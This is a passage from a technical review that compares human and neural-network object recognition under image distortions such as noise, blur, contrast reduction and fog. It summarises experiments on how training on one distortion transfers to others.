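Geirhos and colleagues relate the human result to contrast gain control, in which the visual system adjusts its responses to the average contrast in each part of the scene. They note that the networks had trained almost entirely on full-contrast pictures and suggest building such a mechanism into them. But VGG-16 handled low contrast without one, so whatever limited AlexNet and GoogLeNet here was not common to all standard networks.

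### Fourteen corruptions on a common scale

A common scale of distortion strength would remove part of the difficulty with ranking. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used one based on visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality. VIF models how much information a human viewer could extract from the distorted picture and divides this by the amount in the original. The researchers define visual change as

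Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF),

so 0 means no loss of quality and 1 means that all the visual information is gone. They then plot accuracy against Δv and average it over the whole range, which is the same as taking the area under the curve.

The measure works for changes to pixel values but not for geometric changes such as rotation. The study used 14 corruptions: four kinds of noise, six kinds of blur, two changes of colour, frost and brightness. Nine came from ImageNet-C, where the five standard severities cover 33% to 59% of the Δv range, depending on the corruption. ImageNet-C contains almost no Gaussian noise below a Δv of 0.5, so networks that differ mainly under mild noise can get similar scores on it.

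Shen and colleagues broadly followed the Tübingen protocol but ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk. They excluded people who failed a qualification test or the checks for careless answers, which left 7,718 participants. These participants gave about 70,000 answers on distorted pictures and 50,000 on clean ones, or roughly 16 answers per person, compared with more than a thousand per observer in Tübingen.

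None of the 21 networks tested matched human accuracy over the full range of any corruption. The largest remaining gaps between networks and people were for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once Δv passed 0.85, but less accurate over the rest of the range.

The result for blur seems to conflict with Dodge and Karam, who found that noise harmed their networks more. But few of the 21 networks were standard. Some were trained on much larger collections, and others were trained with methods meant to make them robust. Several of those methods add noise to the training pictures. Noise may have been the worst problem for the networks of 2017 and the one that later training reduced most.

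A standard ResNet-50 was among the 21, and Shen and colleagues give its average accuracy for three of the corruptions. They don't list the human averages, but these can be calculated from their other scores, including the share of the area under the human curve that also lies under the network's curve. For median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, this share is 0.635. The network never did better than people on this corruption, so its average of 0.532 is 63.5% of the human average, which makes the human average 0.838. The calculations for the other two corruptions need a small correction because the network was briefly ahead.

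| Corruption | People | Standard ResNet-50 | Gap, in points | ResNet-50 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 83.8% | 53.2% | 30.6 | 69.4% |
| Glass blur | 82.0% | 46.8% | 35.2 | 64.7% |
| Frost | 81.4% | 42.9% | 38.5 | 57.5% |

Frost was harder for this network than either kind of blur, while people found the three about equally hard. The human averages are also high considering that they include pictures that, as measured by VIF, have hardly any visual information left.

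A short retraining with about 12,000 distorted pictures closed between 38% and 53% of the gap (last column). *Better Models Through Worse Images* similarly reports that networks trained on degraded images match human recognition thresholds more closely than standard networks do.

Shen and colleagues also found that the human curves for Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise did not differ significantly (shot noise is the grain that comes from counting too little light). The same was true of five kinds of blur, with motion blur the exception. The networks, however, did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise at high levels (Δv above 0.8). A larger sample might reveal differences between the human curves, but they must be small compared with the gaps in the table above.

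### Do people degrade gracefully?

In the 2017 noise experiment, people's performance seemed to worsen gradually as noise increased, which engineers call graceful degradation. Their steepest measured decline was about 12 percentage points per 0.1 of added noise width, while the networks lost 46 to 51 points over the first 0.1.

The comparison looks different in terms of ratios, which is roughly how the experimenters spaced their noise levels. To compare confusions at similar accuracy, Geirhos and colleagues looked for the noise width at which each network was about as accurate as people were at a higher width. The accuracies matched to within five percentage points.

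| | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise width for about 46% correct | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Noise width for about 17% correct | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Second width divided by first | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

People could tolerate noise three to six times as wide as the networks could. But once accuracy had dropped to 46%, about the same proportional increase in noise brought both people and networks down to 17%, so on this measure the lower part of the human curve is no gentler than the networks'.

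The larger online sample, from Shen and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Human accuracy declined slowly at first and then much faster past a turning point, which was at a Δv of about 0.8 for Gaussian and uniform noise. The position of the turning point and the slope after it varied between the noise group, the blur group and the remaining corruptions. Some of this shape must come from the scale, because VIF estimates visual information in general and not the information needed to tell a cat from a truck. Even so, "robust up to a point" describes the human curves better than "graceful".

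Beyond that point, people do as badly as networks. In the 2017 experiments, people's accuracy fell to chance (6.25%) at 1% contrast and at the greatest eidolon reach, and to 16.8% under uniform noise with a width of 0.6. VGG-16 was more accurate than people at 1% contrast, presumably because it receives exact pixel values.

As the pictures got worse, people kept spreading their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly gave the same answer to everything. At a noise width of 0.35, where people were still right 45.6% of the time, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. The most common answer also changed with the distortion. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 answered almost only "bottle" under strong uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" under phase noise. Geirhos and colleagues tried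 to even out these answers by flattening a ResNet-50's probabilities and then picking its answers at random in proportion to them. At a noise width of 0.1, making its answers as varied as people's brought its accuracy below 10%, compared with 75% for people.

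## Does training on one distortion protect a network against another?

The networks in the previous section did badly on kinds of pictures that their training had not included. An obvious remedy is to train them on distorted pictures. Dodge and Karam's fine-tuning had helped, although people still did better at the strongest distortions. But training can't cover every possible distortion, so this remedy is limited unless training on some distortions also helps with others. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether it does by training 20 networks on different selections of distortions and testing each network on the full set.

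### Twenty networks

All 20 networks had the same design, a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs instead of 1,000. They started from random weights and trained on the ImageNet photographs that belong to the 16 categories, about a fifth of the collection. Each time a photograph was used in training, the software applied one distortion, at a level drawn at random from the levels used in the tests.

There were nine kinds of training picture: undistorted colour, greyscale, reduced contrast, low-pass filtering, high-pass filtering, phase noise, rotation, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues left out eidolons because generating them was too slow. The networks formed three series, which differed in what they trained on and for how many epochs (passes through the training photographs):

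- Series A had nine networks, each trained on one kind of picture for 100 epochs.
- Series B had nine networks, trained for 200 epochs. In eight of them, half of the pictures had uniform noise and the other half were of one other kind. The ninth trained on uniform noise alone.
- Series C had two networks, each trained on eight of the nine kinds for 200 epochs. One trained without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise.

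The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for series A, at one intermediate level of each distortion. "Specialist" means the network trained on the distortion in that row.

| Test pictures | People | Trained on colour | Trained on greyscale | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, undistorted | 88.5 | 96.7 | 90.6 | – |
| Greyscale | 86.6 | 87.8 | 95.6 | – |
| Contrast 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 89.4 |
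| Low-pass, σ = 7 | 48.5 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 78.4 |
| High-pass, σ = 0.7 | 49.8 | 21.1 | 24.7 | 92.6 |
| Phase noise, 90° | 57.4 | 23.3 | 28.3 | 81.4 |
| Rotation, 90° | 78.5 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 89.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 20% | not tested | 6.1 | 6.4 | 79.4 |
| Uniform noise, w = 0.35 | 45.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 80.3 |

The specialists beat people by 10 to 43 percentage points on every distortion with human data. The comparison is uneven because the specialists had trained on a huge number of pictures with exactly these distortions, while people had only a short practice session. But the result rules out two explanations for the failures of standard networks: that the distorted pictures no longer contain enough information to identify most of the objects, and that a ResNet-50 can't use that information.

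Networks trained on a distortion also stopped giving the same answer to almost every image with that distortion. They spread their answers over the 16 categories about as evenly as people did, even at distortion levels where they were often wrong.

### From one noise to the other

Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise are the hardest test of whether training on one distortion protects against another, because they look alike to people but need different methods to remove. The two test levels were also similar in strength. For a mid-grey pixel, the variance is 0.041 for uniform noise with w = 0.35 and 0.050 for salt-and-pepper noise with p = 20%.

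| Training | Salt-and-pepper noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise only | 79.4 | 10.2 |
| Uniform noise only, 100 epochs | 6.2 | 80.3 |
| Uniform noise only, 200 epochs | 6.2 | 89.8 |
| Both noises | 89.6 | 85.4 |
| All kinds except uniform noise | 78.6 | 11.0 |
| All kinds except salt-and-pepper noise | 13.6 | 71.5 |

A network trained on uniform noise still performed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise, even after 200 epochs of training. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did slightly better than chance on uniform noise, but people scored 45.6% on the same test.

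Networks trained on uniform noise did no better on salt-and-pepper noise when their training also included another kind of picture. In series B, the seven networks trained on such mixtures, none of which contained salt-and-pepper noise, scored between 5.4% and 6.3% on it. One of them had trained on equal parts uniform noise and undistorted colour photographs, so a lack of clean pictures can't explain the failure.

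Training on a broader selection of distortions did not help much either. The series C network trained without uniform noise scored 11.0% on it, compared with 10.2% for the network trained only on salt-and-pepper noise. The series C network trained without salt-and-pepper noise scored 13.6% on it, compared with 6.2% for the network trained only on uniform noise. Networks trained only on the noise they were tested on scored roughly 80%.

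The series C networks did well on every distortion they had trained on, although each kind made up only an eighth of their training pictures. They were never more than nine points behind the specialists and were sometimes slightly ahead. A single network can therefore handle all these distortions, including both types of noise, as the results from training one on both noises confirm. These series C networks failed on the held-out noise because their training didn't lead them to a solution that also worked for it.

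### Gains and losses among the other distortions

Geirhos and colleagues report that in series A, training on one distortion slightly improved accuracy on others in a few cases and reduced it in other cases. They compared the specialists with the network trained on colour photographs. But the distorted test pictures were all grey, so some of a specialist's apparent gain could come from having trained on grey pictures. The greyscale network is therefore a better baseline. The next table shows transfer relative to it, in percentage points, for the five distortions other than noise.

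| Trained on | Low contrast | Low-pass | High-pass | Phase noise | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | – | +0.3 | +5.2 | +2.9 | −3.4 |
| Low-pass | +5.4 | – | −13.0 | −1.3 | −11.5 |
| High-pass | +25.6 | −4.2 | – | +18.3 | −2.9 |
| Phase noise | +2.9 | −0.1 | +3.0 | – | −5.6 |
| Rotation | −4.0 | −6.3 | −16.4 | −3.9 | – |

The choice of baseline matters most for rotation. On rotated pictures, the specialists for contrast, high-pass filtering and phase noise were 1 to 4 points better than the colour network but 3 to 6 points worse than the greyscale network. Differences this small may be due to chance, because there was only one network for each kind of training.

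The two gains from high-pass training are too large to dismiss as slight. The gain on low contrast makes sense, since high-pass filtered pictures are low in contrast. The gain on phase noise is harder to explain, and training on phase noise added only 3 points on high-pass pictures in return. Even with these gains, the high-pass specialist remained less accurate than people on both distortions (39.8% versus 47.6% on low contrast, 46.6% versus 57.4% on phase noise).

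Training on low-pass filtered images made networks worse on high-pass filtered images, and vice versa. One would expect this if networks learn to rely on whatever a distortion leaves intact, because each filter removes what the other keeps. Rotation training didn't help with any other distortion. This is less surprising, since rotation leaves the pixel values unchanged and gives a network no practice with faint or blurred detail.

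The noise specialists seem to show the most harmful transfer, but the cause may be the low contrast of their training pictures rather than the noise. The uniform-noise specialist scored 8.0% on rotated pictures, 35 points below the greyscale network, and the salt-and-pepper specialist did about as badly. Both were also close to chance on undistorted greyscale pictures, with 9.8% and 10.3%. All their training pictures had their contrast cut to 30%, so neither network had trained at full contrast. They did much better at 5% contrast, where they scored about 29%.

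Series B supports this explanation. The network trained on uniform noise and ordinary greyscale pictures scored 41.9% on rotation, almost the same as the network trained on greyscale pictures alone (43.3%). The large loss had disappeared, although the longer training may have contributed. The noise specialists did generalize poorly, but to a change in contrast. An eighth of their training pictures had reduced contrast and no noise, yet they couldn't recognize similar pictures with the contrast restored.

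The reduced contrast also explains the experiment's best apparent case of transfer. The network trained on uniform noise and high-pass filtering scored 79.1% on pictures with 5% contrast, far higher than people did. Contrast reduction was not officially one of its training distortions, but half of its training pictures had reduced contrast and most of the others were faint too.

### Transfer between kinds of blur

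Two years earlier, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) had found much more transfer between more closely related distortions in an engineering study, *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, which did not test people. They took a VGG-16 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for three epochs on blurred pictures, usually mixed with sharp ones.

They used three kinds of blur. Defocus blur averages each pixel over a disc, whose radius sets the strength. Straight motion blur averages along a line. Camera shake averages along a random curved path, and the test used different paths from training. The table gives the percentage of images for which the correct label was among the network's five guesses, the rule used in the ImageNet challenge.

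| Test pictures | No fine-tuning | Sharp and defocus, radius 2 to 8 | Defocus only, radius 8 | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Training on camera shake raised accuracy on strong defocus blur by 21 points, about four-fifths of the gain from training on that blur together with sharp pictures. Training on defocus blur improved accuracy on camera shake nearly 60% as much as training on camera shake itself did. Camera-shake training also raised accuracy on straight motion blur by 5 points, but defocus training slightly reduced it.

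Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute the loss to the direction of the blur. Disc blur removes fine detail equally in all directions, whereas straight motion removes it in only one, so training on disc blur includes no images blurred in a single direction. Camera shake follows paths of many shapes, which may be why training on it helped with both of the other blurs. If so, variety within a distortion type matters as well as the number of types.

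The network trained only on strong defocus blur had the highest accuracy on that blur, but its accuracy on sharp pictures fell from 90.9% to 16.1%. It also did worse than the original network on every other blur in the table. Adding sharp pictures to the training prevented nearly all of these losses and lowered accuracy on the strong defocus blur by only half a percentage point. The 2018 noise specialists were similarly narrow, since their training never included ordinary full-contrast pictures.

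Transfer between blurs is consistent with the failure between noises. The three blurs all weaken fine detail and leave coarse structure mostly intact, so a network that learns to use coarse structure can improve on all three. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise have much less in common in how they change single pixels. Transfer was also easier to detect in the blur tests, because the original network was still right on 61% to 83% of the blurred pictures, so even a small change would show up. On both noises, the 2018 networks started from chance.

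Another early study, *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhou, Song and Cheung, 2017), provides little evidence about transfer because its networks were trained and tested on the same distortions: motion blur, defocus blur, weak Gaussian noise and a combination of the three. Its results instead concern which layers of a network can be retrained to correct for distortion. Retraining only the first three layers of AlexNet on pictures with all three distortions lowered its error rate on such pictures from 53.1% to 47.7%, without changing its 42.9% error rate on clean pictures. In a smaller network for tiny colour pictures, retraining the first three layers worked about as well as retraining all of them.

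This would fit the idea that a network learns a low-level correction for one distortion. However, Vasiljevic and colleagues compared VGG-16's responses to sharp and blurred versions of the same picture and found that fine-tuning made the responses similar only in the later layers. The two findings are compatible, because changing the early layers also changes the input to the later ones. Neither study tested whether changes in early or late layers transfer better to other distortions.

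### What could change the conclusion?

The 2018 experiment has several limitations, but not all of them affect its main result, the failure to generalize between the two noises. The reduced contrast and lack of colour can't explain this failure, because Geirhos and colleagues prepared the pictures for both noises in the same way. The difference between 100 and 200 training epochs can't explain it either, because the failure occurred with both. That difference does make series A and B hard to compare, since doubling the training time alone raised the uniform-noise specialist from 80.3% to 89.8% on its own noise.

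The experiment has no human data for salt-and-pepper noise, only the researchers' informal impression that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise. This gap matters less now, since people in Shen and colleagues' study did about equally well with uniform noise and coloured salt-and-pepper noise. The researchers also didn't train people on one noise and then test them on the other, so the human column shows how well people recognize distorted pictures but doesn't measure how much they gain from practice with a different distortion.

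Testing at only one noise level is a more serious limitation. At w = 0.35, the networks without noise training were at chance, so only a large improvement in a specialist would have been detectable. In the 2017 experiment, standard networks were still well above chance at w = 0.1. Training on salt-and-pepper noise might have helped at that level without raising accuracy at w = 0.35. If so, the claim of practically no transfer would be too strong, though people would still be far ahead at w = 0.35.

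The failure may also depend on the training photographs and the network design. The networks were trained on a fifth of ImageNet and had to tell apart only 16 broad categories, so they may have learned a narrower range of features than networks trained to distinguish 1,000. All 20 were ResNet-50s, so the experiment can't show whether the weakness is specific to that design or common to neural networks in general. In later work, training on noise did improve performance on other distortions, which suggests that at least part of the failure came from how these networks were trained.

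Series C is also a narrower test than "all distortions but one" suggests. Two of its eight kinds of training picture were undistorted colour and greyscale photographs. Of the six distortions, only one was a noise applied to individual pixels, and it was the one most similar to the held-out noise. The networks had therefore seen only one kind of pixel noise, which gave them little basis for learning what different kinds have in common. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that training on distorted pictures "alone may be insufficient" to make networks generalize. The experiment supports this conclusion for the distortions they used, but it can't show whether training on many kinds of noise would also fail.

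## When does training on distortions transfer to new ones?

Later experiments found more transfer than Geirhos and colleagues did in 2018. Training on one kind of noise sometimes improved accuracy on blur, pixelation and even salt-and-pepper noise. The 2018 network trained only on uniform noise had stayed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise. The gains varied widely between distortions, and some came with lower accuracy elsewhere.

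### Tuning the noise

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on pictures with Gaussian noise, keeping half of each batch clean. They repeated this with different noise strengths and tested each network on ImageNet-C. The best standard deviation was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is strong enough to turn nearly a third of the pixels in a mid-grey area completely black or white.

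Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, so part of any gain comes from a distortion the network was trained on. To avoid this, Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas and isn't among the fifteen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five severities.

| Test pictures | Standard ResNet-50 | Trained on speckle noise | Trained on Gaussian noise |
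|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 55 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 49 | 57 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 32 | 38 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 43 | 47 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 49 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 58 | 62 |
| Snow | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| Fog | 46 | 46 | 44 |
| All fifteen corruptions | 39.2 | 46.4 | 49.4 |
| The twelve other than noise | 42.3 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

Impulse noise is the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, so the test in the second row nearly repeats the 2018 one, but with the opposite result. Training on Gaussian noise more than doubled accuracy on impulse noise. Accuracy on the twelve corruptions other than noise rose less, by 4.8 percentage points on average, and did not improve for contrast or fog. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed (76.1% before, 75.9% after).

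The researchers chose the noise strength based on ImageNet-C scores, so the test wasn't entirely new to the method. When they instead drew the strength at random from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses for Gaussian noise (0.08 to 0.38), accuracy on the twelve other corruptions fell from 47.1% to 45.2%.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, which they trained at the same time to cause as many errors as possible. This raised the overall score to 51.1%, but the score without noise corruptions rose only to 47.7%. The noise was still white, meaning that it was uncorrelated between pixels. A version that let the noise in neighbouring pixels vary together scored higher on snow (39% instead of 36%), which also covers small patches of a picture.

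### Similar distortions benefit most

Snow and locally correlated noise look somewhat alike, and this kind of resemblance may explain many other cases of transfer. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Networks trained on shifted and stretched pictures became better at classifying motion-blurred ones, although motion blur was not one of the distortions used in training. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlapping shifted copies look like a blur.

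To test the idea more widely, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of resemblance. They used the last layer before the output of a network that had trained without the distortions in question. Write h(x) for the activity in that layer when the network receives picture x. A distortion t then has the position

f(t) = average over pictures of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

which describes how t shifts the activity on average. Two distortions are similar if their positions are close together.

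A training procedure usually produces many different distortions, so there are several ways to define its distance from a test distortion. One could compare the average position of the training distortions with the average position of the test distortion. But in a trial with a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. A few relevant examples were enough, even though they barely moved the average. Mintun and colleagues therefore measure from the nearest training example:

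minimal sample distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

where a runs over a large sample of training distortions (100,000 in their experiments) and c over random versions of the test distortion.

Researchers combined nine simple transformations, five geometric and four of colour, in all 512 possible ways and trained a network on each combination. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the distorted version of CIFAR-10, networks tended to make fewer errors when their training was closer to the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6 between distance and error. Brightness was an exception. "Solarize", a colour transformation that creates bright pixels, brought the training closer to impulse noise and reduced errors on it, but did little for motion blur.

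If resemblance matters this much, a good score on ImageNet-C may not carry over to other distortions. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new distortions and kept the ten farthest from those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that a standard ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on the old one (57.7% and 58.1%). They finalized this set before testing any of the training methods below. The table shows how much each method reduced the error rate, in percentage points.

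| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (a learned mixture of ordinary transformations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (Gaussian noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise, locally correlated (Rusak and colleagues) | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix (several chains of transformations, blended) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (changes made inside a network that processes the picture) | 17.1 | 9.4 |

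Every method helped less on the new set of distortions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix did equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new set Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its advantage, while AugMix, which varies the pictures in more ways, kept more than half. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than distorted training pictures showed no consistent drop, so the new set wasn't simply harder.

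The averages also hide large differences between distortions. For the network trained on adversarial noise, 3.3 of the 3.8 points came from a single distortion, "blue noise sample", where its error rate was 35.8%, compared with 68.6% for the standard network. It did worse than the standard network on six of the ten distortions. Mintun and colleagues note that blue noise sample is conceptually similar to impulse noise, although their measure places the two far apart. The measure can therefore miss a similarity that matters. It also describes similarity for a network, which may differ from what a person sees.

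### Coarse and fine patterns

Resemblance in a network's last layer predicts transfer but doesn't explain it. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency, the fineness of the striped patterns that make up an image. In photographs, coarse patterns (low frequencies) are the strongest. White noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so a larger share of its strength is in fine patterns. A network can cope with noise by relying on coarse patterns and ignoring fine ones. This should also help with blur and pixelation, which mainly alter fine detail, but hurt performance under fog or reduced contrast, which mainly alter coarse patterns.

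Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise, drawing the standard deviation for each batch between 0 and 0.4. They trained another network without noise, using a low-pass filter to remove fine detail from every picture before it entered the network. If noise training works by making a network ignore fine detail, the two networks should have similar strengths and weaknesses.

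| Test pictures | Standard | Trained on noise | With low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 |
| Impulse noise | 42.1 | 67.9 | 47.4 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 |

The two networks matched in which distortions they improved on and which they got worse on, but the filter added only about 4 points on Gaussian noise, compared with 25 for noise training. (The percentages aren't comparable with those of Rusak and colleagues, who used the compressed ImageNet-C files.) Ignoring fine detail can therefore explain whether performance rose or fell better than it can explain by how much, and a network trained on noise must learn more than to blur its input.

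In another test, Yin and colleagues added wave patterns to pictures, one frequency at a time. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training made the network much more robust to fine patterns but slightly less robust to the coarsest ones. When the researchers added random noise only at the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

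Training on noise with the same frequencies as fog made a network worse at recognizing objects in fog, although the explanation suggests it should help. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with "fog noise" that matched fog's average strength at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest. They suspect that networks can learn to ignore fine patterns but not coarse ones, because coarse patterns contain so much of what identifies an object.

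The frequency account also has trouble explaining the 2018 networks' results on salt-and-pepper and uniform noise. Both types of noise are white, meaning their power is spread roughly evenly across spatial frequencies. If that account were right, training on one should have made the networks robust to the other, but it didn't.

### People and networks in white and correlated noise

All of these tests measured only networks. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, compared networks with people, using types of noise with different mixes of frequencies. For white noise, they drew each pixel's value independently from a bell curve. For correlated noise, they combined the average amplitudes of their test photographs, which are strongest at low frequencies, with random phases.

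Twenty people saw 800 greyscale photographs for 200 ms each and chose among 16 categories, such as bison, owl, teapot and jeep. These weren't the categories of the Tübingen protocol. The eight standard networks ranged from AlexNet to ResNet-152. Each test picture was a blend,

T = w·S + (1 − w)·N,

where S is the photograph, N the noise and w the photograph's share, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only photograph). People saw ten values of w between 0.05 and 0.75, and the networks twenty between 0.05 and 1. Jang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracies of each person and network and read off the value of w at which it crossed 50%. A lower threshold means that the observer needs less of the photograph.

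| | White noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People did better than the networks with both kinds of noise, but correlated noise was harder for people and white noise was harder for seven of the eight networks. Judging by the thresholds, people tolerated white noise about 3.4 times as strong, relative to the photograph, as the networks did, but correlated noise only about 1.8 times as strong. Jang and colleagues didn't match the strength of the two noises, so we can't tell from the thresholds which is harder in general. That mismatch doesn't explain why people and networks differed in which noise was harder, because both saw the same blends.

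Jang and colleagues had not expected white noise to be the networks' weak point. Averaging over neighbouring pixels removes much of white noise but does little against correlated noise, where neighbouring pixels have similar errors. The results suggest that people's visual systems do some averaging of this kind and that the networks don't.

### What noise training changed

The researchers then fine-tuned VGG-19, already trained on ImageNet, on noisy pictures from the 16 categories. Training at a single noise level improved the network on noisy pictures but made it worse on clean ones. Adding clean pictures to the training set solved this, and the best results came from noisy pictures with w = 0.2, where four-fifths of the blend is noise. At w = 0.1, the task was too hard for the network to learn from.

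The final network was trained on clean pictures and on both white and correlated noise, with w between 0.2 and 0.99. Its thresholds were lower than all 20 people's in both types of noise. White noise was also easier for it than correlated noise, as it is for people. This match required training on both types, since networks trained on only one improved only on that one.

Noise training changed the later layers most. Jang and colleagues compared each layer's response to a clean picture with its response to a noisy version. The effect of the noise grew from layer to layer in the standard network, while the effect of white noise shrank in the noise-trained network. The two networks differed clearly only from the fourth layer on. This agrees with Vasiljevic and colleagues' results after training on blur, and it suggests that the network gradually averages over larger and larger areas instead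 of applying a single filter at the start.

### Predicting which pictures people can recognize

A network can match people's average accuracy but make its errors on different pictures. To compare individual pictures, Jang and colleagues had another 20 people watch each of the 800 photographs emerge from white noise. The photograph's share of the image rose by 0.025 every 400 ms until the observer pressed a key and named the object. Earlier correct answers earned more money. Observers were right 90.3% of the time. Each photograph's human threshold was the average share at which observers recognized it correctly.

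For the networks, the threshold was the share at which accuracy reached 90% over 50 random noise patterns. The researchers excluded about a tenth of the pictures because they couldn't determine a meaningful threshold for them. The correlation with human thresholds was 0.24 (6% of the variance) for a standard VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures, and 0.53 (28%) for the noise-trained one. Two randomly chosen halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so the noise-trained network still didn't capture most of what makes a picture easy or hard for people.

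Observers also painted over the parts of each picture that had helped them recognize it. Jang and colleagues compared these areas with the pixels that contributed most to each network's answer, which they estimated with a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The pixels matched the painted areas well for both networks on nearly clean pictures, but only for the noise-trained network in heavier noise.

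### Comparison with brain activity

Jang and colleagues also used functional magnetic resonance imaging to measure brain activity in eight people. The participants viewed photographs of 16 objects, each without noise, in white noise and in correlated noise, and reported whether the object was animate. The photograph made up 40% of each noisy image.

The researchers trained a statistical classifier to identify an object's category from brain responses to clean pictures, then tested it on responses to noisy ones. In the early visual areas (V1 to V4), the classifier was most accurate for clean pictures, less accurate for pictures with white noise and least accurate for those with correlated noise. In areas that respond to whole objects, white noise made no significant difference to its accuracy, as one would expect if these areas pool information over larger parts of the picture.

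The researchers calculated how similar the responses to each pair of the 48 pictures were in each brain area and each network layer, then correlated the brain similarities with the network similarities. The first three layers of the standard and noise-trained networks matched the brain data about equally well. From the fourth layer on, the noise-trained network matched better. Some of this improvement may reflect how the network groups pictures by noise rather than how it represents objects, because the comparison included pairs with different kinds of noise.

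### Distortions outside the training

Jang and colleagues tested transfer to salt-and-pepper noise and to low-pass and high-pass filtering, using the 2018 methods. Networks trained on white Gaussian noise and clean pictures did much better than standard ones on salt-and-pepper noise. Training on correlated noise improved performance on high-pass filtered pictures but somewhat worsened it on low-pass filtered ones. Training on both kinds of noise preserved the improvement without worsening performance on low-pass filtered pictures.

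They also tested the networks on photographs of vehicles, 102 taken in real bad weather such as rain, snow or fog and 102 in clear conditions. One VGG-19 had been trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, with equal shares of clean pictures, pictures with white noise and pictures with correlated noise. It did better than a standard VGG-19 on the bad-weather photographs and equally well on the clear ones. The advantage was significant for photographs that human raters had judged moderately or strongly noisy. This result is more encouraging than the poor results for artificial fog, but it comes from one pair of networks and eight kinds of vehicle.

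### Why did the 2018 networks fail?

The studies conflict most clearly on salt-and-pepper noise. The table shows how they differed. It gives the strength of the training noise as its standard deviation divided by the photograph's contrast, because the same noise hides more of a low-contrast picture.

| | Geirhos and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet |
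| Training noise | Uniform | Gaussian | Gaussian |
| Relative strength | 0 to 1.73, average 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Clean pictures in training | None or half | Half | Yes |
| Accuracy on salt-and-pepper or impulse noise | At chance | 57%, up from 24% | Much better than standard |

Clean pictures can't explain the difference, because adding them to the training didn't help the 2018 networks on salt-and-pepper noise. They do seem to prevent losses on other distortions. After noise training, the network of Yin and colleagues, which had noise in every batch, lost about 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast, while the network of Rusak and colleagues lost 2 points on fog and none on contrast.

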